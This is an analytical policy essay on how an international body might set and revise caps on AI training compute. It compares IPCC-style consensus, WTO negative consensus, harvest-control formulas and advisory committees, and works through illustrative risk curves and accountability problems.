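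### What happens when nobody agrees

In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, compared the approval process to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments "can only move things out". For an assessment, the worst result is a shorter document whose remaining sentences are as accurate as before.

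A threshold is different because it remains in force, and its effect changes even if nobody votes to change it. If consensus failed for three years and efficiency improved 3x a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. On the invented curve, the chance that the cap was too high would rise from about 2% to 15%. At 10x a year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP, about what the leading models of late 2026 took to train.

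So in a dispute about a ban, a consensus rule favours whichever government wants the looser cap, and that advantage grows with every year of deadlock.

The effect is largely reversed for a threshold that only triggers reporting or testing. Developers can keep training larger models, so more of them cross the threshold if it stays the same. A developer whose largest run took 10^24 FLOP, and whose runs grew 5x a year, would pass a reporting threshold of 10^25 in about 17 months. Companies that want fewer duties then need the threshold changed, so a veto helps their opponents. Roughly this has happened with the EU's threshold, although the cause was the Commission's inaction, not a veto.

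A reporting threshold that is never updated still misses increasingly capable models just below it, but this is much less serious than a ban that stops covering what it was meant to prohibit without anyone noticing.

One remedy is to change the default outcome. A treaty could set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and cut it by two-thirds every year unless the members agreed to stop the cuts. Deadlock would then favour B, which would give A a reason to bargain.

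This schedule would be wrong whenever efficiency didn't improve by exactly 3x a year. If the real rate were 2x, after three years the cap would allow only about 30% of the effective compute it allowed at the start, and A could fairly complain. If the rate were 10x, the cap would be 37 times too loose by then. A scheduled cut is a poor substitute for regular measurement, but it is better than a fixed number, which assumes no improvement when even a slow rate might be 2x a year.

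### Whether consensus buys commitment

The best counterargument is that a number has little effect unless powerful governments commit to it. Even if an expert committee voted 40 to 0 for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a training run above that cap in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would continue. If the United States and China had both approved the number, they would find it much harder to ignore. Dubash and colleagues make the equivalent argument about the IPCC.

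The reply is correct about the original agreement. States join treaties only by consent, and no cap would work without the consent of the two countries with most of the computing power. The reply is less convincing as a reason to require new consent for every update.

IPCC approval has also committed governments less than its defenders suggest. In 2018 governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5 °C of warming line by line. The American delegation then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings, according to De Pryck and Hulme. At the next climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. A government can treat its approval of a compute cap just as lightly, and that approval doesn't give anyone else the means to inspect its data centres.

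Governments can instead commit to a procedure for changing the number, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did when they accepted its rule on adjustments. Their original consent served the purpose that Dubash expects repeated approval to serve. A compute treaty could do the same, although a government might refuse to join if it couldn't veto later changes. Negotiators would then have to decide whether a treaty with a veto was worth having. Such a treaty might be useful for a few years if the first threshold was low enough.

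### Majority votes and emergency cuts

Majority voting would stop A from winning by refusing everything, if there were enough other members to outvote it. In a council of only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so voting would change nothing. Adding members would help, but a majority that outvoted both countries would control only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. It could declare a lower cap but would have little power to enforce it.

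The vote would still matter, because a government with a veto can prevent a rule from existing, while a government that is outvoted has to break the rule openly if it wants to continue. Some governments would break it anyway, but others would worry about sanctions, losing access to chips, or what the other side would do in return.

A bare majority seems too weak for this, as the Codex vote on ractopamine showed. A two-thirds majority that included at least one of the two leading countries would be harder to dismiss, and neither country could block a change alone. Both would dislike that rule, and negotiators might not get it.

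The members also have to be willing to vote. The IPCC is stricter about consensus in practice than its written principles require. The principles let governments record their differences over a report, and they refer procedural disputes to the WMO's general regulations, which provide for voting. Yet Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist and IPCC author, told Howard that "any diplomat can veto any sentence", and since 2023 governments have argued about the timetable of the seventh assessment without settling it. A compute treaty should set a date for the vote, so that no chair has to decide that consensus has failed.

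Emergency powers such as MIRI's thirty-day rule deal with sudden discoveries that can't wait for an annual vote. But at 3x a year, efficiency improves only about 9% in thirty days, so the cap loosens too gradually to look like an emergency. An official who used the power to correct for this would need a new order every month, and the old cap would return whenever the council failed to confirm one.

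A body that set a ban would want votes at fixed dates to keep up with efficiency gains, and temporary emergency cuts to the threshold to deal with surprises. Votes also make emergency cuts more useful, because a majority can confirm a cut even if one government would have let it lapse.

### What the authors can refuse

In principle, governments at the IPCC can't make the summary contradict the science. The authors sit on the podium, assess each proposed change and suggest wording that fits the chapters. De Pryck explains that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the panel to severe criticism.

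This power is considerable in disputes about facts. In 2021, Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate "unequivocal", and the authors replied that it was a statement of fact. The word stayed, and Saudi Arabia accepted a compromise elsewhere in the sentence.

It would be much weaker in a dispute about a cap. On the invented curve, a 5% tolerance gives a cap of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and a 20% tolerance gives 5.5 × 10^25. A delegate could propose either number without contradicting the chapters, so the experts could object only if the delegate also made a false claim about the risk.

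The rule should therefore also allow the experts to publish their estimate of the risk next to whatever number governments choose, and governments should not be able to edit it. For example, if the experts estimated a 25% chance that a cap of 10^26 FLOP was too high, governments could still choose that cap, but the estimate would appear beside it and they could no longer describe the cap as cautious.

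Authors have occasionally used a stronger threat. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report when the authors threatened to resign. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" and reached agreement the next day. The threat worked because the governments wanted a report and couldn't get one without authors. A government that was happy with the existing cap would lose nothing if its experts resigned, and might welcome it.

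Experts on a threshold body could also change their recommendation because they expected governments to object. De Pryck notes that IPCC authors and officers try to predict which statements governments will refuse, and sometimes censor themselves. An expert who thought the evidence supported 10^23 FLOP might recommend 10^24 because governments were more likely to approve it. Governments would then start bargaining from a published number that already included a political concession.

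### The chapters and the dissents

The 2014 dispute did little damage to the evidence because governments accept the underlying chapters without line edits. A session report from the IPCC (2014) notes changes to the underlying report to make it consistent with the approved summary, so Stavins slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the approval process left the chapters "completely untouched". But the income data that governments had cut from the summary stayed in the chapters, where other researchers could use it.

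A threshold-setting body should keep this procedure but drop the consistency rule. Once governments have chosen a number, nobody should adjust the analysis to fit it. If the chapters support a lower cap than the one in force, readers should be able to see the difference.

During a deadlock, protected chapters can also show how much weaker the cap has become, even though they can't change it. This makes it harder for a government to pretend that a frozen number is a stable policy. Published advice on Atlantic tuna similarly made the excessive quotas easy to see.

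Governments can dissent at the IPCC with little consequence. After the figures were removed from the 2014 summary, thirteen delegations recorded reservations about the income groups that remained in the full report. The Bahamas wrote that it would "not consider ourselves bound to the use thereof". Bolivia thought the groups could be appropriate for presenting scientific results but might not be for making policy. The governments accepted the report anyway, and the objections did no harm because a country can ignore a way of sorting data without stopping others from using it.

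A government that didn't consider itself bound by a compute cap would be a much bigger problem. If the United States or China could exempt itself by filing a reservation, as members of the tuna commission can by objecting in time, much of the world's most advanced training could continue above the limit. The other country would probably then file a reservation too.

The record of dissent is still worth keeping as long as it exempts nobody. A government that thought a threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too strict could write that it would have chosen 10^26, explain why, and state how much risk it was willing to accept. Its companies would have to comply with the 10^24 threshold, and the experts could respond to its argument before the next vote.

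## Separating the assessment from the choice of number

At least four designs would produce a threshold without asking the experts who assess the evidence to prescribe one. Experts could publish a table of thresholds and let governments choose one. Governments could agree on a formula in advance and have experts estimate its inputs. A separate committee could recommend one number, and governments would have to give reasons for departing from it. Or a recommendation could take effect automatically unless governments agreed to block it.

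To compare the designs, suppose governments ask each body what the cap on training compute should be. Suppose also that the experts in every body accept the invented danger curve used earlier, with its central estimate of 10^27 FLOP.

### A table to choose from

| Tolerated chance that the cap is too high | Cap (FLOP) | Rough cost of the largest legal run | Could a developer legally train another DeepSeek-R1? |
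|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 × 10^25 | $55 million | Yes |
| 5% | 3.4 × 10^24 | $3.4 million | No |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10^23 | $320,000 | No |

The costs are based on MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP. Every row is a conditional statement, so even a body bound by the IPCC's rule could publish the table.

The closest model is Edenhofer and Kowarsch's *Cartography of policy paths* (2015), which compares assessors to map-makers. Edenhofer and Kowarsch don't want experts to choose society's goals. But they also reject having politicians fix a goal and experts find the best way to reach it, because nobody can judge a goal sensibly without knowing what reaching it would involve. Suppose governments aim to limit warming to 2 °C, and the cheapest route needs so much land for energy crops that food prices rise. Governments might then give more weight to food supplies, or even revise the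 2 °C goal.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want experts to define the problem together with the people it affects, then describe several policy routes with different goals and report the costs, risks and side effects of each. For climate, they suggest comparing worlds that warm by 1.5, 2 and 3.5 °C. Scientists need to agree only that each route is described soundly, not which one is best. Politicians choose after a public debate, and researchers later study the policy's effects.

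A compute table that followed this approach would need more columns, such as delays to medical research and how easily inspectors could catch violations. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that such mapping takes immense effort, which is a problem for a number that needs revising every year. Experts could update the caps annually and the other columns less often.

Governments still have to pick a row from the table to set a threshold, and two governments that disagreed about the number will probably disagree about the row. But they would have to argue more honestly, because a government that wanted a looser cap would have to ask for a riskier row.

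### A formula agreed in advance

Fisheries managers already use this design when they adopt a harvest control rule. For compute, governments might fix a tolerance of 5% and this rule:

log10(cap) = *m* − 1.645 × *s*

Experts supply *m*, the logarithm of their central estimate (27 in the example), and *s*, the standard deviation (1.5). If efficiency triples over the next year and the experts learn nothing else, *m* falls by 0.48 and the cap falls without a vote from 3.4 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

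If better research also reduced *s* from 1.5 to 1.2, the cap would be 3.5 × 10^24, almost the same as before. The formula therefore gives companies that want a higher cap a reason to fund research into where the danger lies, although they would prefer research that raised *m*.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch would object that governments shouldn't commit to 5% before seeing what it leads to. That seems right, and publishing the table before setting the formula would solve the problem.

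Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In the last and most ambitious of their four options, the government would set a maximum level of risk instead of a compute threshold, and independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company was running. A company could then do more training if it had a strong case that the training was safe.

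Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11% in a year. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the combined annual risk would be about 45%. Few governments would knowingly accept that, so before adopting a limit they would need to see the risk it allows across the whole industry over several years. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and concede that this option is less robust than the others to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessment is subjective.

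### A committee that recommends one number

A separate committee would use the experts' curve to recommend a single cap. It might choose 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and explain that it considers a 5% risk the most that society should accept. If a government preferred 10^25 FLOP, it would have to publish its reasons, as British ministers must when they depart from advice on carbon budgets. Since the curve would be public, the government would have to justify accepting a risk of about 9%.

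The UK's Climate Change Committee both analyses the evidence and makes the recommendation. Giving these jobs to separate bodies would let a scientist who disagreed with the 5% still endorse the curve. It would also let the committee choosing the number include people who know little about AI but a lot about weighing risks, such as economists, doctors and former regulators. However, a minister could exploit disagreements between the two bodies.

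### A number that takes effect unless governments block it

The World Trade Organization uses this design for trade disputes. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a country that thinks another has broken trade rules can ask for a panel, usually of three people, which normally reports within six months. Member governments must adopt the report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. Japan's trade ministry, METI, calls this the "negative consensus method". Rejection would need the winning country's agreement, so adoption is practically automatic. Before 1995, the losing country alone could block a report.

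For compute, a cap announced by a panel, such as 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would become binding after 60 days unless all the governments objected. In the earlier example, government A wants a cap of 10^26, government B wants 10^23 and the current cap is 10^24. The panel could choose any number from 10^23 to 10^26, because A would not object to an increase in that range and B would not object to a cut. Under ordinary consensus, no change within that range could pass.

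A thousandfold range gives far too much discretion to a panel that is supposed to leave policy to governments. The WTO avoids this problem because its rulings "cannot add to or diminish" the rights and obligations members have already accepted. A compute panel would need a similar limit. If the treaty specified the harm to prevent and a 5% tolerance, the panel could decide only which cap met that standard.

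Negotiators could also make changes easier to block, for example by letting a majority stop one, as the EU's threshold rule does. Letting a single member stop a change, as in one version of MIRI's draft (Scher et al.), would restore A's veto.

### Recent proposals for separate bodies

Besides MIRI's draft, several plans from 2025 and 2026 separate assessment from standard-setting, though they differ in how they would turn an estimate into a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier plans and proposes a conditional treaty. Some of the plans it reviews give the two jobs to separate bodies, including an International AI Organisation suggested by Robert Trager and colleagues. It finds that proposed international agreements generally set lower compute thresholds than existing laws.

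*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an International AI Agency on the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would begin by testing leading models and sharing data. Governments would then develop common safeguards at summits, and the agency would eventually monitor compliance and pilot inspections of data centres. None of the plan's five stages is for choosing a compute threshold, so governments would presumably have to bargain over one at the summits.

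*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing risk and draws on other institutions for enforceable ways to settle disputes. This division is sensible, but the paper credits the IPCC with "policy-relevant recommendations". The panel's rule forbids recommendations, so a body that copied the IPCC would not provide them.

### Value judgements in the estimates

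Experts who never choose a tolerance still choose how to estimate the danger, and this can matter just as much. The invented example uses a bell curve. Suppose the experts used a curve with fatter tails instead, meaning that it gives more weight to extreme values, but kept the same centre and the same two-in-three range. (The figures here use a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

| Tolerance | Cap from the bell curve | Cap from the fatter-tailed curve |
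|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^21 |

At a 1% tolerance, changing the shape of the curve lowers the cap about 160-fold, nearly as much as lowering the tolerance from 20% to 1% did. No available evidence could show which shape is right, so an expert who is especially worried about catastrophe might well pick the curve with fatter tails.

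Experts don't agree on the method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, found no consensus on the state of the art. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident because they can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. One leading proposal builds scenarios of how harm might happen and estimates the probability of each. Another uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that experts update as evidence comes in. Two competent teams could therefore easily produce different curves.

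*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a philosophy thesis, makes a similar criticism of Edenhofer and Kowarsch, concluding that assessors can't leave all the value judgements to politicians because every decision in an assessment involves some.

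They are right that the separation is never complete, but it can still be worth having. The fatter tails barely change the cap at a 20% tolerance and lower it only threefold at 5%, though at 1% the experts would in effect be setting policy. The formula is therefore reasonably safe from this objection if governments avoid very small tolerances and write the method into the agreement.

Another weakness of the table is that whoever picks the rows can influence the choice, because people offered three options often take the middle one. With rows of 1%, 5% and 20%, the middle cap is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but with rows of 5%, 20% and 50%, it is 16 times higher. Critics of the IPCC's carbon-capture pathways made a similar complaint about the options the modellers offered. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would have policymakers and other affected groups help select the options. For compute, an easier answer is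 to publish the whole curve and its alternatives, so that anyone can look up the cap for any tolerance.

The committee can state its value judgements openly, because making them is its job. Brown and Havstad want scientists to state such judgements in their publications too, and point out that people once raised similar objections to declaring conflicts of interest, which is now routine. Experiments suggest that such openness can reduce scientists' credibility somewhat, but a committee that hid its 5% would lose far more credibility once somebody found out. A panel whose numbers take effect automatically needs a stricter safeguard. Governments could let a second panel review only whether the first had followed the agreed method, much as WTO appeals cover only questions of law.

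### Pressure on the experts

A government that can't change the rule will try to change the estimate. Brown and Havstad warn that a body with wide public authority, answerable only to its own norms, is "a tempting political target". Jackson and colleagues see the appeal of an IPCC for AI risk but expect it to face the same political pressure that the IPCC faces because it works by consensus. For them, shielding such a body from that pressure while keeping it legitimate is a problem of political design.

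The formula is the most vulnerable of the four designs to manipulation, because raising *m* from 27 to 28 would raise the cap tenfold without anyone voting for it. The best defence is to take the median of many independent estimates. Suppose nine experts each estimate *m*, and a company persuades one of them to say 36 instead of 27. The average rises by 1, which raises the cap tenfold. The median moves at most to the next expert's estimate, which will probably be close. To move it further, the company would have to persuade several experts, which would be harder to keep secret. Independence also depends on who pays the experts. If AI companies could choose and pay the assessors in Lifland and colleagues' scheme, the assessors would have an obvious reason to find little risk.

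Governments have less reason to pressure the experts who prepare a table of options, since they can choose a riskier row instead. A minister can also reject a committee's advice, but one who would rather not publish reasons for doing so may appoint members who will recommend the number the minister wants. Staggered fixed terms and nominations from several institutions would slow this down.

The WTO's rules protect its panellists fairly well. Governments may not instruct or try to influence them, citizens of the countries in a dispute normally can't judge it, and neither side may contact the panel privately about the case. The nationality rule would be awkward for compute thresholds, because the United States and China have many of the people who know most about training large models.

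WTO dispute reports take effect unless every member objects, but appointing judges to the Appellate Body requires ordinary consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. The United States, which thought the judges had exceeded their powers, blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new case. A panel's report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can now block a report by appealing to a body with no judges, which the rule on reports was designed to prevent.

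A compute treaty could prevent this by keeping members in office until governments replaced them, or by letting governments appoint them by majority vote. It could also keep a new cap in force during an appeal. A powerful government could still leave the treaty, but that would be more conspicuous than failing to fill a vacancy.

### Who answers for the number

Suppose a developer legally trains a model just below a cap of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model does enormous harm. If the cap came from the formula, ministers could say they had followed the experts, and the experts could say they had only supplied two estimates. The politicians who chose the 5% might have left office years earlier. Edenhofer and Kowarsch similarly complain that, under the usual models of expert advice, nobody feels responsible for a policy's practical consequences.

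The harm alone wouldn't show who was at fault. A cap with a 5% risk should turn out too high about one time in twenty even if everyone does their job perfectly. An inquiry would have to examine whether the estimates were reasonable when the experts made them and whether 5% was an acceptable risk.

The reply is to make someone responsible for each part of the formula. The experts would sign the estimates, and each new government would have to confirm the 5% tolerance or propose another within, say, six months of taking office. Ministers could then no longer blame their predecessors for the tolerance.

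The table makes responsibility clearer, because governments visibly choose the row. But experts may then leave governments to choose without the help they need. *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022) defends a "no-passing-the-buck principle", under which scientists should offer their judgement whenever they can and public policy needs it. The principle is aimed at scientists who hedge their claims to avoid value judgements. Experts who supply a table of caps with no advice would still be giving their judgement on the risk of every cap, though the table might look like another way to avoid value judgements. A committee could advise on which risk to accept.

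A committee publicly recommends one number, but a minister who accepts it can deflect blame by citing the advice. Requiring ministers to explain why they accept a recommendation, as well as why they refuse one, would help, because they would then have to defend the 5% in public.

The blocking rule is the worst of the four on this count. Governments could tell angry companies, or grieving citizens, that they had never voted for the cap. The best reply is that the governments chose the rule, the goal and the panel's members, and that each could still record its objections. This is only a partial reply, because a voter who wanted a different cap would have no obvious person to vote out.

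### What happens without an agreed goal

A goal for compute consists of which harm to prevent and how much of it to tolerate. The designs differ in how much of the goal governments have to settle first.

| Design | What governments must agree on first | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Nothing | Experts publish a separate table for each harm, and the existing cap, if there is one, stays until governments pick a row |
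| Formula | The harm, the tolerance and the rule | Nobody can calculate a cap |
| Committee | Preferably the harm | The committee chooses a goal itself, and the losers call its advice political |
| Blocking rule | The harm, the tolerance and how to appoint the panel | The panel makes policy, and governments refuse to join or stop cooperating |

Governments that fear different harms could still share a formula by setting a tolerance for each harm and applying the lowest resulting cap. If one government worried about superintelligence and another about biological weapons, both would get at least the protection they asked for. This wouldn't satisfy people like David Sacks, who mainly want to limit how many companies the rules cover, because they want a different kind of threshold.

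Agreeing on a tolerance may be easier than agreeing on a cap, since a government doesn't know exactly what cap a 5% tolerance will produce in three years. But it will have a fair idea of the first cap and may judge the tolerance mainly by that. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tolerance before the experts publish their first estimates, though they would then be choosing without the information that Edenhofer and Kowarsch think they need.

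The UN's scientific panel could include a table in its 2027 report under its present mandate, because it would recommend nothing. The formula and the blocking rule would each need a new law or treaty. If Edenhofer and Kowarsch are right that people revise their goals once they see the consequences, publishing the table might also help governments agree on one.
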